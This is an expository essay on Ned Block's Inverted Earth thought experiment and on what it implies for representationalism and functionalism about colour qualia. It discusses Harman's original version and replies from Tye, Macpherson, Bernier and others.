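# The Inverted Earth thought experiment and the separation of qualia from intentional content

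## What qualia, content and representationalism are

Inverted Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about a planet where every object has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. A person travels there wearing lenses that invert colours, so the two inversions cancel and everything looks the way it did at home. In *Inverted Earth*, the philosopher Ned Block (1990) used the case to argue that what a colour experience is like for someone and what it represents about the world are separate, so that one can change without the other. If he is right, a popular way of explaining consciousness in physical terms fails, because it treats the two as the same thing. Philosophers on both sides use the same technical terms, but not always in the same sense, and clarifying those senses removes part of the apparent disagreement.

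### Phenomenal character and qualia

When you look at a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one, all in good light, there is something it is like to see each of them, and seeing the crimson patch is more like seeing the vermilion one than like seeing the turquoise one. What it is like to have an experience is its *phenomenal character*, and *qualia* (singular *quale*) are the properties that make up phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the source of this example, describes the experience of crimson as having one quale that the other two experiences lack and a broader one that it shares with the experience of vermilion and with experiences of blood and ripe tomatoes. The phrase "the property of being an experience in which something looks red" picks out this broader quale without defining it, much as "the last man to walk on the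 moon" picks out Eugene Cernan without giving the meaning of his name. Philosophers dispute whether having the quale simply is having something look red to you, so a definition should not settle the question.

Block (1995) grants in *Qualia* that hardly anyone denies that there are qualia in this neutral sense. He then considers adding to the definition that these experiential properties are not intentional, functional or purely cognitive. (Intentional properties concern what a state represents, and functional ones concern what it does.) With that clause added, the existence of qualia becomes what Inverted Earth is supposed to prove. Block allows that even in this strong sense, qualia might turn out to be physiological states.

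Fred Dretske, one of the main defenders of the view that Block attacks, uses "qualia" in yet another sense, to mean the ways objects appear. Red is a way that tomatoes appear, so for him red is a quale, and it belongs to the tomato. Readers who take his claims about qualia to be about properties of experiences will misunderstand him. His talk of the redness that a tomato appears to have translates easily into the neutral vocabulary as talk of whatever property the experience has when a tomato appears that way.

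### Intentional content

An experience of a blue sky is also about the sky, which it represents as blue. Its *intentional content* is what it represents the world as being like, in this case *that the sky is blue*. ("Intentional" here does not mean "deliberate".) Content can be true or false. If a grey sky looks blue through a tinted window, the experience has the same content but is mistaken. Beliefs have content too. A person who believes that the sky is blue represents it as blue even with their eyes shut.

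A property of a mind is *narrow* if any two people who are exactly alike on the inside must share it. It is *wide* if it depends partly on the person's surroundings or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses being a mosquito bite as a non-mental example of a wide property. A surgeon could make a mark that matched a real bite in every internal respect, but it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it.

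The best-known argument that something mental can be wide in this way comes from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, it quenches thirst, and the locals call it "water". He set the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same inner monologue, yet the man on Earth refers to H2O when he says "water", and his duplicate refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", because people fix the meaning of such a word by pointing at samples around them and meaning whatever is the same liquid as those samples. Chemistry determines which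 liquids are the same, whatever the speaker knows about it.

Putnam's conclusion concerned words, but it carries over to thoughts. The man on Earth believes that water quenches thirst, while his duplicate, who has never come across water, believes something about XYZ. Tyler Burge argued that a community's linguistic habits can make the same sort of difference. A woman who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh has a false belief about arthritis, which affects only the joints. Had she grown up among people who used "arthritis" for a broader range of ailments, the same internal state would have been a true belief about something else. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 poll, 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that some mental content is wide, against 20% for the opposite view. Someone could also accept what Putnam and Burge say about beliefs and still doubt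 that the content of a colour experience depends on the person's surroundings.

*Covariation theories* try to explain how surroundings could help fix content. On such a theory, an inner state represents whatever it regularly responds to in the subject's normal surroundings. For example, if a state of your visual system occurs when you look at tomatoes, blood and fire engines, and seldom otherwise, it represents red. The restriction to normal surroundings makes room for mistakes. A white wall under a red lamp may cause the same state, but white walls are not its usual cause, so the state still represents red and the experience of the wall is wrong. If a person's normal surroundings changed so that green things regularly caused the state, it would come to represent green. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, places this theory at the centre of the dispute between Block,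 who holds that the case defeats it, and Michael Tye and William Lycan, who hold that it does not.

On a *history-based theory*, by contrast, an inner state represents what evolution or learning selected it to indicate. In 1981 Dretske explained content through informational links between inner states and the world, but by 1995 he held a history-based theory. As Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) summarise it in *Tracking representationalism*, a state represents a property just in case it has the function of indicating that property, and our sensory states get their functions from their evolutionary history. If natural selection preserved a visual state in our ancestors because it signalled red things, the state represents red in us. It would still represent red in someone who, because of unusual lenses or lighting, now has it only in front of green things. In practice, these theories assign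 the same content to a person's visual states in the conditions in which human vision evolved, but they assign different contents once the conditions change, because the history stays the same.

### Representationalism

Most philosophers accept that visual experiences have content. *Representationalism* is the much stronger view that phenomenal character is, or is fixed by, a certain kind of intentional content. The *identity claim* is that phenomenal character is a kind of intentional content, so that what it is like to see a ripe tomato just is the experience's representing something red in the right way. Tye holds this view, identifying phenomenal character with whatever representational content satisfies certain "further conditions". The weaker *supervenience claim* is that two experiences cannot differ in phenomenal character without differing in content. If seeing a crimson patch is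 unlike seeing a turquoise one, the two experiences must represent the patches differently.

The identity claim implies the supervenience claim, but not the other way round. The supervenience claim allows two experiences to represent different colours but feel exactly alike, which the identity claim rules out.

The "further conditions" are needed because many things represent red without being like the experience of seeing a tomato. A French speaker who writes "rouge" on a blackboard represents red, as does someone who merely thinks about red, and presumably some early stage of visual processing of which nobody is aware. Dretske and Tye therefore require that the representation be available to the person's thinking but, unlike a thought, not be conceptual. Lycan holds that each sense has its own way of representing, which he explains by functional role, so seeing a shape and feeling it can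 differ in character even when they have the same content.

Introspection gives one reason to hold the view. In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Harman (1990) described a woman, Eloise, looking at a tree. All the colours she experiences seem to her to be colours of the tree and its surroundings. If she were looking at a painting of a unicorn, she could attend to the paint that depicts it. She finds no such "mental paint" in her experience of the tree, and Harman predicted that anyone who tries this will find only features of the tree. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of experience. *The Argument from Diaphanousness* opens with a remark by G. E. Moore, who had noticed something similar long before Harman. According to Moore, someone who turns their attention to their own sensation of blue finds only the colour, and the rest of the sensation is "as if it were diaphanous".

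By itself, the observation supports only the claim that experiences represent the colours of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives two premises that would support a stronger conclusion, namely that any additional mental features of a perceptual state would show up in introspection and that none ever do. Critics mostly dispute the second premise. Block points out that a person with blurred vision can notice the blur as well as the things seen, and Brian Loar thinks that people can, with a deliberate effort of imagination, become aware of qualities of the experience itself. Tye answers such cases one at a time, arguing that each apparent extra feature of the experience is really a difference in what it represents.

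The other main reason is the hope of a materialist account of consciousness, one on which everything about the mind is physical. The same encyclopedia entry shows the attraction with an argument against materialism in which each step looks plausible. Bertie sees a red flash bulb go off and then experiences a green after-image, so he is experiencing a green thing. Suppose that nothing physical in front of him is green. Nothing inside his head is green either, and a physical green thing would have to be in one of those two places. The green thing is therefore not physical, so Bertie's experience contains something nonphysical and materialism is false.

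A representationalist accepts that there is a green thing Bertie experiences, but only in the sense in which there is a god whom the Greeks worshipped and nobody worships now. Saying this does not commit anyone to the god's existence. Bertie's experience represents a green blob at a certain spot in the room, but no such blob exists. The greenness is a colour that the experience wrongly attributes to something outside him, so nothing green has to exist, either in his head or in a nonphysical realm.

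This solves the problem of the after-image and suggests a larger programme, which Bourget and Mendelovici describe in two steps. The first is to explain phenomenal character as a kind of intentional content. The second is to explain content as a physical relation between brain and environment, using theories of covariation and evolutionary history. The programme won't persuade dualists, who already accept nonphysical properties. Materialists also have an older alternative, which holds that Bertie's experience involves no green thing, real or unreal, and that he merely senses "greenly". This proposal has trouble with complex scenes, since someone who senses bluely, roundly, redly and squarely might be seeing a blue circle and a red square or a red circle and a blue square.

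Both theories of content make content wide. If phenomenal character is the same thing as wide content, it is wide too, and two people with exactly similar brains could differ in what it is like for them to look at the sky. Dretske and Lycan defend this view, which is called *phenomenal externalism*. Sydney Shoemaker, Terry Horgan and David Chalmers are representationalists who reject it, so they need some kind of content that internal duplicates must share.

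### Functionalism and the inverted spectrum

Block aimed Inverted Earth at functionalism as well as at representationalism. *Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, which consists of what causes it, which other states it interacts with and what behaviour it leads to. The experience of red would be, roughly, the state that red things cause and that leads people to judge things red and to brake at traffic lights. Functionalists differ over where such a role begins and ends. A *short-arm* role stops at the skin, running from stimulation of the eye to movements of the body. A *long-arm* role includes things in the world, running from the tomato itself to what the person does with it. Block set out to refute the long-arm version, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inverted qualia. On this version, an experience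 has the quale we associate with red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it properly in thinking about red things and acting on them. Long-arm roles are wide in the same way as Putnam's meanings, because they can change when a person's surroundings change, even if everything inside the person stays the same.

The older colour argument against functionalism is the *inverted spectrum*. In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, while both men called the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow" and neither could ever find out. In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor used the idea to argue that if two people's experiences could have the same causal roles but different phenomenal character, phenomenal character is not a causal role. Such a pair may not be possible, however. The most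 vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with the two swapped would judge the "blues" to be lighter, and the swap could be detected. A functionalist can also reply that the two people's brains must differ, and that the different brain states are two ways of having the same experience. These cases keep the surroundings fixed and vary something inside the person, whereas Inverted Earth varies the colours of things and uses lenses to keep the inside of the person the same.

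## How the story goes, in Harman's version and in Block's

Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in a 1982 paper to illustrate how the way things look to someone could depend on their surroundings. Block later used it to attack the kind of view Harman had used it to support. Bartlett complains that Block credits Harman with the invention without mentioning what Harman used it for, and thinks this omission has confused philosophers about which side has to prove its case. The stories also differ in that Harman's main character has to get used to the lenses, whereas Block's does not.

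### Harman's version

Harman's paper was about meaning. In a later version, included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he builds his theory from four claims. Words get their meanings from the thoughts they can express, thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and concepts get their contents from their functional role, which is what they do in a person's perception, reasoning and action. The fourth claim is that this role includes past, present and future things outside the person. For instance, people apply the concept of green in response to green things, and use it to keep track of objects and to tell when fruit is unripe. This is a long-arm role because it includes the fruit itself.

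An objector might say that such a theory leaves out what colours look like. Suppose that you put in contact lenses that invert colours, so that the sky looks yellow and ripe apples look green. You learn to call the green-looking apples "red" and to pick them when you want ripe ones, and after some years you do this without thinking. Harman argued that if you adapt perfectly, ripe apples look red to you again, and you haven't merely got used to their looking green. His reason was that your colour concepts do everything they used to do and the lenses are now part of your normal conditions. He compared this to wearing lenses that turn the scene upside down, and cited wearers' reports that the world tends to look the right way up again as they adapt.

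Harman then described Inverted Earth, where duplicates of us live among objects of the opposite colours and speak something that sounds like English. They call their yellow sky "blue". Harman held that the sky looks yellow to them, because yellow things normally evoke the concept they express with "blue".

One of these people then puts in inverting lenses. Until then, her yellow sky caused the brain state that yellow things cause in people on Earth, and she called it "blue". With the lenses in, the same sky causes the brain state that blue things cause on Earth. At first she gets the colours of things wrong, but she adapts and calls the sky "blue" again. Her colour experience now has the same physical basis as that of someone on Earth looking at a blue sky, but Harman held that the two skies still look different. In the 1982 text, which Bartlett quotes, hers looks orange and the one on Earth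 looks blue. Harman took orange as the opposite of blue there, where Block has yellow. For Harman, how the sky looks to her depends on how her brain state works in the conditions that are normal for her.

Harman accepted a strange consequence for a brain that forms by chance in empty space and is just like yours as you look at a clear sky. Whether its experience is of blue or of yellow depends on which planet's conditions count as normal for it, and he thought any choice between the two planets would be arbitrary.

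Putnam's Twin Earth needs no lenses, because XYZ looks and tastes like water and a man who moved there overnight would carry on as before. Without the lenses, a man who woke up on Inverted Earth would notice that the sky was yellow and say so. As Bartlett explains, something in the man's body would have to produce the remark, and anyone who thinks that experience depends only on the brain could attribute the change in his experience to that internal change. The lenses keep his internal state the same, so only his surroundings can make a difference.

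### Block's version

Block kept the planet and the lenses but gave the lenses to a visitor. Speaks (2007) quotes Block's description at length in *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*. Objects on Inverted Earth really have the swapped colours, so scientists from Earth would agree that the sky there is yellow. The colour words are swapped too. If linguists took a local to a neutral place, where they had no idea what colours to expect, they would have to conclude that he uses "red" to mean what we mean by "green". A paint shop on Earth filling an Inverted Earth order for "green paint" would have to send red. The locals therefore speak truly when they call their yellow sky "blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inverted qualia adds that the light is the same as on Earth and that black, white and grey are unchanged, so snow is still white.

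One night, mad scientists knock someone out on Earth, insert the lenses in his eyes, change the pigment of his skin and take him to Inverted Earth. There he replaces a counterpart whose life matches his in everything except the colours of things. The lenses make everything on the planet look the way he expects, but his body comes from Earth, so without the new pigment his own feet would look the wrong colour to him.

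In the morning he notices no difference. The sky is yellow, but it looks blue to him because the lenses give his eyes the same input that a blue sky would give them without the lenses. When he remarks on how blue it is, the neighbours agree. Block adds that we can suppose his brain is in exactly the physiological state it would have been in if he had stayed at home.

On that first day, according to Block, the traveller and his neighbours agree only in words. He thinks that the sky is blue, as he would have at home the day before, and now he is mistaken. His neighbours use the same words to express the true thought that it is yellow. But Block holds that, given enough time, the physical and linguistic surroundings would change the contents of the traveller's mental states to match theirs. Someone the scientists kidnapped at 15 would, 50 years later, use "red" to mean green. Block thinks that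 what it is like for him to look at things would have stayed the same throughout.

The table follows three objects through the story. B, G and R stand for the qualia, in the neutral sense, that blue, green and red things produced in the traveller on Earth.

| | Sky | Grass | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on Earth | blue | green | red |
| Colour on Inverted Earth | yellow | red | green |
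| Colour signal after the lenses | blue | green | red |
| Word used on both planets | "blue" | "green" | "red" |
| Content, on Earth | blue | green | red |
| Quale, on Earth | B | G | R |
| Content, on arrival | blue (false) | green (false) | red (false) |
| Quale, on arrival | B | G | R |
| Content, settled (Block's verdict) | yellow (true) | red (true) | green (true) |
| Quale, settled (Block's verdict) | B | G | R |

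Harman would accept Block's account of the settled traveller's intentional contents but not of his qualia. If the traveller has come to represent the sky as yellow, then on Harman's view it looks yellow to him, and it should produce the quale that yellow things used to produce. Tye has read the story as assuming that the qualia stay the same. Bartlett corrects him, since one can describe the kidnapping, the lenses and the decades that follow without saying how things look at the end.

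### A traveller who knows, and a pair of twins

In a 1996 paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Block added that the traveller could know that he is on Inverted Earth and try to speak the local language. This answers an objection to the earlier version, in which the man is kidnapped and has no idea that he has left home. He presumably intends to go on using "blue" for the colour he learned to call blue as a child, so someone could insist that he is still wrong about the sky after 50 years. A traveller who knows about the move and decides to use colour words as the locals do has no such intention, so he means yellow when he says "blue", just as they do.

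The change affects the earlier part of the story too. On his first morning, an informed traveller knows that the sky is yellow, even though his experience still represents it as blue, much as someone can know that two lines are equal and still see one as longer. His decision settles what his words mean, and probably what he thinks when he uses them. It is less clear that a decision could affect what his visual experience represents, which is the content at issue for a representationalist.

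In *Qualia*, Block gives a version without the journey. He imagines that you have an identical twin who received inverting lenses at birth and grew up with an adoptive family on Inverted Earth. Blue things cause one pattern of activity in your brain, which Block calls Z-oscillations, and yellow things cause another, W-oscillations. In your twin, the reverse is true. Each of you is now looking at your own sky. You have Z-oscillations because your sky is blue, and he has them because his is yellow. You both say "How blue!", and your brains could be molecularly identical.

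If you and your twin each match the sky to colour chips made on Earth, you pick a blue chip and he picks a yellow one. When he says "How blue!", he means that the sky is yellow, because he has spoken the local dialect all his life. Block concludes that the two of you represent different colours while having the same qualia.

The twin version avoids the questions of how long a traveller's contents take to change and whether old intentions keep them from changing. But nobody has lived both lives and can report that they were alike, so the claim that the twins have the same qualia rests on the principle that qualia depend only on the brain, which phenomenal externalists reject. The kidnapping version doesn't need that principle, at least for the first day, because the traveller wakes up in a new place and notices no difference. Block presents these as two separate ways of making the argument.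 For readers who doubt that a whole planet could have its colours reversed, he also suggests two people who grow up in separate rooms, with everything in one room the complementary colour of its counterpart in the other.

### Why Block preferred it to the inverted spectrum

In the abstract of his 1990 paper, Block claims that the Inverted Earth argument is better than the one from the inverted spectrum. One reason is that it avoids a functionalist reply about different brain states. Even if red things cause in one person the local brain activity that green things cause in another, the functionalist can identify the experience with a larger brain state, which includes the tendency to say "red" and to class what one sees with blood and fire engines. Block concedes that this reply leaves the defender of the inverted spectrum "stymied". It does not work against the Inverted Earth argument, because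 the twins' brains match in both the local and the larger state.

A defender of the inverted spectrum can also describe one person at different times. In Block's version, quoted by Speaks, a man with normal vision receives inverting lenses and says that grass looks red. After a period of confusion he adapts and calls grass "green" without having to think, although he remembers that it used to look to him the way blood looks now. Then he gets amnesia about the time before the lenses. He now functions just as he did at the start, but his qualia are apparently inverted. The advantage of this version is that the man's own testimony supports the inversion until the amnesia.

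Critics have questioned each of the changes the man goes through. Block lists Daniel Dennett, who objects to the description of the man both when he first has the lenses and after he adapts; Georges Rey, who objects to it after he adapts; and Stephen White, who objects to the amnesia. Block considers the adaptation the weakest part. All the man's responses to colours have to change while he adapts, so a functionalist can ask why what it is like to see red things should stay the same. Perhaps his qualia gradually turn back, as Harman would expect. The man's memories don't settle whether this happens, because someone who applied colour words exactly as he always had, but seemed to remember that everything once looked different, might reasonably wonder whether he was misremembering.

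Block thought he could defeat these criticisms directly, but he designed Inverted Earth to avoid them. The traveller never has to adapt, because from the start the signals reaching his eyes are the same as before. He still calls the sky "blue", so he has no words to relearn, and he has no memories of an inversion that amnesia would need to erase. Harman's lens-wearer does have to adapt, so some of the doubts about the man with the inverted spectrum also apply to her.

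Unlike the inverted spectrum, which is meant to involve different qualia with the same function, Inverted Earth is meant to be a case where qualia stay the same while functions and contents differ. Block therefore avoids these doubts, since he no longer has to show that the traveller's qualia survive a process of adaptation. But he does have to show that the traveller's contents change, even though nothing inside the traveller needs to change with them.

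### Whether human colours can be swapped

Both versions assume that one can exchange every colour for its opposite and that lenses can then undo the exchange perfectly. The asymmetry of human colour space, already a problem for Locke, makes this doubtful. Vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. An inversion would therefore have to turn some distinguishable purples into the same yellowish green. If two flowers that differ on Earth had counterparts of exactly the same colour on Inverted Earth, no lens could restore the difference, and the traveller might notice that they now matched. Dark colours are also a problem, since a dark yellow is brown, which looks quite unlike yellow, whereas a dark blue is still blue.

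The vision scientist Stephen Palmer described a swap of only red and green, which avoids the problem about lightness. The sky would then stay blue, so the argument would have to rely on the grass and the fire hydrants. Even then, the uneven spacing of the hues could make the swap detectable.

C. L. Hardin raised a common objection to the inverted spectrum. He argued that red is intrinsically warm and green intrinsically cool, so a person with the two swapped would either behave differently from the rest of us or have an incoherent experience of cool red. Block replies that warmth and coolness could be inverted along with the colours. He also notes that the objection doesn't apply to Inverted Earth, because that case doesn't involve two people who function alike but have different qualia. When the traveller looks at a fire hydrant, he has the same quale he always had, and it can be as warm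 as before.

Block replied to the general objection in 1990 that there could be a race of people very much like us, with colour vision and colour sensations, whose physiology allowed the swap. A functionalist, he wrote, "can hardly be satisfied" with a theory that is true of our experiences but not of theirs. He later gave an example of how small the difference between such people and us might be. English speakers have a separate name for light red, "pink", but none for light green, perhaps because of human genes. But there could be people with nearly the same visual experience who found it equally natural to name both shades, and genetic engineers might even produce them.

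This is a reasonable answer to theories of what colour experience is, because such theories have to hold for every creature that has it. But it assumes that a creature with a symmetrical colour space is possible. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that no such creature is possible, because any space of perceptible qualities must be asymmetrical. Shoemaker had suggested black-and-white vision as a simpler case, with each shade of grey exchanged for its opposite. Even there the symmetry is questionable, because black and white are connected differently with light and shadow.

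The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry about the reply. It suggests that once Block relies on imaginary creatures, Inverted Earth may not be essential to the case against functionalism, because a *zombie*, a functional duplicate of a person with no consciousness, would refute the theory more simply. But someone can find one of these possibilities believable without believing in the other. Shoemaker thinks that inverted spectra make sense and that zombies do not. A being who differs from us only in having a more regular colour space also seems much easier to believe in than one who behaves like us and feels nothing.

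## What the argument says and which theories it targets

Suppose that creatures with a symmetrical colour space are possible, and that one of them travels to Inverted Earth. Block's argument then has five steps.

1. *The content-shift premise.* The settled traveller's colour experiences represent different colours from those that the same inner states represented on Earth.
2. *The sameness premise.* The phenomenal character produced by each of those inner states is the same for the settled traveller as it was on Earth.
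3. So two of his experiences, one on Earth and one decades later, have the same phenomenal character and different intentional content (from 1 and 2).
4. If phenomenal character were the same thing as intentional content, experiences with the same phenomenal character would have the same content.
5. So phenomenal character is not the same thing as intentional content (from 3 and 4).

Step 4 holds for any identity. If being a bachelor is the same thing as being an unmarried man, two people who are alike in one of these respects must be alike in the other. A representationalist can therefore resist the argument only by denying one of the two premises. The argument doesn't require that anyone has been to Inverted Earth, because the identity claim is about what phenomenal character is and so must hold for every possible experience. But the conclusion covers only the kind of content that the content-shift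 premise is about, and phenomenal character might still be some narrow kind of content that stays the same after the move.

According to *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* (Macpherson 2005), Block bases his case for the content shift on what externalists already hold about words and beliefs. Yellow things now cause the traveller's thoughts about the colour of the sky, and he defers to neighbours who mean yellow by "blue", so in time he comes to believe that the sky is yellow. His experience also changes in content, because yellow things now normally cause it and it leads him to believe that something yellow is in front of him. For the sameness premise, Block relies on the traveller noticing no difference at any point.

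Bartlett thinks that the burden of proof falls on the covariation theorist. Covariation theorists already accept the content shift, so Block doesn't have to prove it to them. If they also accept the identity claim, they must hold that the traveller's qualia change even though nothing relevant in his brain changes. Bartlett argues that they must give a positive reason to believe this, not just criticise Block's case that the qualia stay the same. He draws a comparison with Twin Earth, which made externalism about thoughts attractive because people found it natural to say that the two men think about different liquids. Harman's Inverted Earth was supposed to do the same for colour experience, but few philosophers, even among externalists, find it natural to say that the traveller's qualia change.

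This is fair to anyone who offers Inverted Earth as evidence for representationalism. But a covariation theorist might have other reasons for the view, such as the transparency of experience or the hope of a materialist theory of consciousness. They could accept the change in qualia as a surprising consequence of a theory they already had grounds to believe. They would need stronger grounds to accept a more surprising consequence.

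### Two skies, and a tomato and a lawn

The premises yield two comparisons between the traveller's experiences, and each comparison threatens a different version of representationalism. As before, B, R and G are the qualia that blue, red and green things produced in him on Earth.

| | Sky on Earth | Sky on Inverted Earth, settled | Tomato on Earth | Grass on Inverted Earth, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
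| Content | blue | yellow | red | red |
| Quale | B | B | R | G |

The two skies are the counterexample in step 3, where the quale stays the same and the content differs. They count against the identity claim and also against the claim that experiences with the same phenomenal character must have the same content. Chen (2021), in *Converse Intentionalism and Experiential Content*, calls this second claim *converse intentionalism*. The identity claim entails it, because if phenomenal character and content are one thing, neither can vary without the other. According to Speaks, the case refutes converse intentionalism "in the first instance".

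Converse intentionalism also appeals to philosophers who have no interest in reducing consciousness to anything physical. They often imagine a brain in a vat, with electrodes giving it experiences just like yours. Many people find it obvious that the brain would seem to see flowers and rivers, as you do, and would be badly mistaken. One natural explanation is that experiences that feel the same represent the same things. Intuitions about the vat conflict with Block's verdict on the settled traveller, whose experiences are supposed to lose their usual contents when his surroundings change. The brain's experiences seem to keep theirs even though its surroundings are nothing like yours. Someone who accepts both verdicts would have to say that they concern different kinds of content.

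Chen replaces converse intentionalism with a weaker principle, on which experiences have the same content if they share both their phenomenal character and their psychological role. This avoids the problem only if the role includes the colours of the things the traveller deals with. His brain works as it did at home, so a role confined to the brain would be the same at both stages, and his experiences of the two skies would be a counterexample to the weaker principle too.

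Tye and Brian McLaughlin have pointed out that the two skies do not refute the supervenience claim, because it only concerns experiences that differ in phenomenal character. Similarly, two students who take the same exam can't get different totals unless they get different marks on some question, but they can get the same total with different marks on individual questions. A representationalist could therefore give up the identity claim, accept that experiences of blue and of yellow can have the same quale, and keep the weaker supervenience claim.

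Macpherson blocks this reply with another pair of experiences. The settled traveller's experience of the sky represents yellow, as did his experiences of bananas on Earth. But the bananas looked yellow to him, while the sky looks the way blue things used to look. These two experiences have the same content but differ in phenomenal character, which the supervenience claim rules out.

The tomato and the lawn in the table are another example. On Earth, tomatoes produced R in the traveller and grass produced G, and nobody doubts that R and G differ. According to the sameness premise, the grass on Inverted Earth still produces G. According to the content-shift premise, his experience of it now represents red, as his experiences of tomatoes did on Earth. A tomato and a lawn also differ in shape and texture, so a stricter test would use two identical red cards. He looks at one on Earth before the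 kidnapping and at the other through his lenses 50 years later. If Block is right, both experiences represent a red card, but only the one on Earth has R.

The extra conditions that Dretske and Tye place on content don't distinguish the traveller's experiences of the two cards, because both experiences meet them. Lycan's appeal to differences between the senses doesn't distinguish them either, because both are visual.

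The comparison of the cards needs a stronger assumption than the comparison of the skies, which requires only that the content change in some way. For the cards, the content has to change to a colour that the traveller could already represent on Earth with a different quale. If his experiences came to represent colours that no human being had ever seen, the identity claim would still fail, but there would be no earlier experience with the same content to compare with the later one. Block's story satisfies the stronger assumption because the colours on Inverted Earth are our own colours rearranged.

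Someone could still hold a limited version of the supervenience claim, on which it is true of one person at one time, since at any one stage of his life the traveller's colour experiences differ in content whenever they differ in quale. But this theory would be much less interesting, because a representationalist who wants to explain what it is like to see red needs an account that applies to more than one person, and to the same person in different decades.

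### Functional roles inside and outside the skin

Long-arm functionalism faces a similar argument. On Block's formula, an experience has R if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it properly in thought and action. The settled traveller's experience of his lawn meets both conditions. The lawn is red, and red things have caused this kind of experience in his everyday life for decades. He uses it to tell healthy grass from dead grass and to describe the lawn in a language whose word "green" means red. The formula therefore implies that his experience has R, but the sameness premise implies that it has G. The formula also fails in the other direction, because his experience of a fire hydrant has R although the hydrant is green and he uses the experience to deal with green things.

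This argument needs the claim that the traveller's long-arm roles change, not the parallel premise that his intentional contents shift, so it would still apply to a functionalist who didn't believe in intentional content at all. This claim is in some ways easier to defend than the content-shift premise, since part of a long-arm role is observable behaviour, such as which colour chip someone picks to match the sky. But the words "in the right circumstances" give the functionalist a possible reply. If wearing inverting lenses never counts as the right circumstances, however long someone wears them, then what happens while the traveller is wearing them doesn't change the role of his experiences.

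Inverted Earth doesn't challenge a functionalism whose roles extend no further than the body. When the traveller looks at the sky, his retinas send the same signals as they did at home, the signals lead to the same brain state, and he makes the same remark about how blue it is. The role and the quale are both unchanged, as the theory requires. The role has to start behind the lenses, because the light that reaches the front of his eyes is different. Inverted Earth also doesn't challenge a computational theory that describes only what happens inside the head, because that theory would give the same description of the traveller at every stage. This limits a claim in the abstract of Block's 1990 paper, which presents Inverted Earth as another way to reach the conclusion of the inverted spectrum argument, itself a challenge to "the computational approach to the mind".

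Block has a different argument against short-arm roles. He asks what purely internal difference could make one experience an experience of red and another an experience of green. Beliefs and desires about coloured things, such as the belief that blood is red, are the natural candidate, but they do not make the difference if someone could see both colours without such beliefs and desires. One such person might grow up in a room where a computer controls the colour of everything and nothing keeps its colour for more than 10 seconds. She could see red and green but would have no chance to learn which things are red or to prefer red fruit to green. Another might have normal colour perception but have forgotten every fact about colours.

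A short-arm functionalist could answer that both people still compare colours. The woman in the room can tell that an orange patch is more like a red one than a blue one, and perhaps each colour has a unique place in the pattern of such comparisons. This may well be true of humans, whose colour space is asymmetrical. But in a creature with a symmetrical colour space, red and green could be swapped without changing the pattern, and the functionalist would again face the problem of the inverted spectrum. Block's argument against short-arm roles therefore depends on the possibility of such creatures, just as the inverted spectrum argument does.

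### Bernier's charge of incoherence

Speaks suggests that we could simply ask the settled traveller whether things look the way they used to. Bernier (2000), in *Fonctionnalisme et similarité phénoménale*, argues that the answer would ruin Block's case. His traveller falls asleep in a hammock in Martinique, under a clear blue sky, and wakes up in a matching hammock on Inverted Earth. After a long time there, he must be able to make two true statements:

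- The sky looks the same colour to me now as it did in the past.
- The sky looks blue to me.

Bernier thinks we accept the sameness premise only because we can imagine being the traveller, remembering the old sky and correctly judging that the new one looks the same. If the traveller could not remember the old sky, he would have no more reason to say the two looked alike than to say they looked different.

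Bernier then asks which language the traveller is speaking. He assumes that Block makes the content of a colour experience depend on what the person's colour words mean, so the content changes only if the traveller has switched to the local language. "Looks the same colour as" means the same in both languages, but "looks blue" doesn't. In the language of Earth, roughly, something looks blue to you if it looks the way Earth's sky looks to you without inverting lenses. In the language of Inverted Earth, it has to look the way the sky there looks to you without inverting lenses, which for the traveller would be yellow. Because he wears the lenses, the sky there doesn't look yellow to him. "The sky looks blue to me" is therefore true if he is speaking the language of Earth and false if he is speaking the local one. Bernier concludes that if we imagine him speaking truly, we are imagining that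 his words have kept their old meanings, and so his experiences have kept their old contents.

Bernier supports this with the general principle that if two things look the same colour to someone, one looks blue to that person if and only if the other does. The traveller could infer from his two statements that the sky on Earth looked blue to him as well. Bernier thinks this makes sense in the language of Earth but is incoherent in the local one. He thinks the early and late experiences have the same content and the same functional role, and that Block's distinction between phenomenal and intentional content collapses.

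The objection depends heavily on the assumption about words. A monkey has no colour words, but if its visual states represent colours, inverting lenses and a move to Inverted Earth should raise the same question about them. Block mentions the physical environment as well as the linguistic one, and in Macpherson's account he also appeals to the normal causes of the experience. If a covariation theory is right, the traveller's experience of the sky represents yellow because yellow things regularly cause it, whichever language he speaks. Bernier himself ends by calling the assumption misleading. Rejecting it removes Block's linguistic reason for the content shift but not the one based on the physical environment.

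"Looks the same colour" is also ambiguous. It could mean that two experiences are alike in phenomenal character, or that they represent their objects as having the same colour. Block holds, coherently, that the traveller's experiences of the two skies are alike in the first way but not the second. Bernier's analysis gives "looks" a single sense, which has to cover both what an experience is like and what it represents. This assumes that phenomenal character and content go together, which is the question in dispute.

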